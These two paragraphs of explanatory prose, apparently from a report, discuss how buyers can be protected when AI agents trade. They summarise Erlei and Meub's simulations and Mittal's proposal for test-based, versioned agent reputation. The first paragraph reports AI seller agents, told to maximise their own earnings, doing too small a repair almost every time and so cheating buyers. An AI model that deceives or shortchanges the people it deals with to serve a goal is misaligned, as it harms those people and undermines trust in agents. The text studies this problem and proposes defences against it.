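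Even good feedback may not be enough to protect buyers when agents do the buying. Erlei and Meub ran longer simulations in which the same buyers and sellers traded for 16 rounds and buyers learned after each round what they had earned. In some markets buyers could recognise individual sellers and so avoid any that had cheated them. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings still did too small a repair almost every time. The four buyers together earned $55 when they could recognise these sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated aim, buyers earned $184 if they could recognise them and $103 if they couldn't. In an earlier laboratory version with people, sellers cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them.

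Mittal proposes basing an agent's reputation on tests rather than satisfaction. A buyer can first give the agent a task with a known answer, or ask for a signed record of a public test that anyone can rerun. The record should name the version tested and expire after a set time, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. Mittal accepts that some skills are too expensive to retest. For those, the buyer has to trust whoever ran the test.
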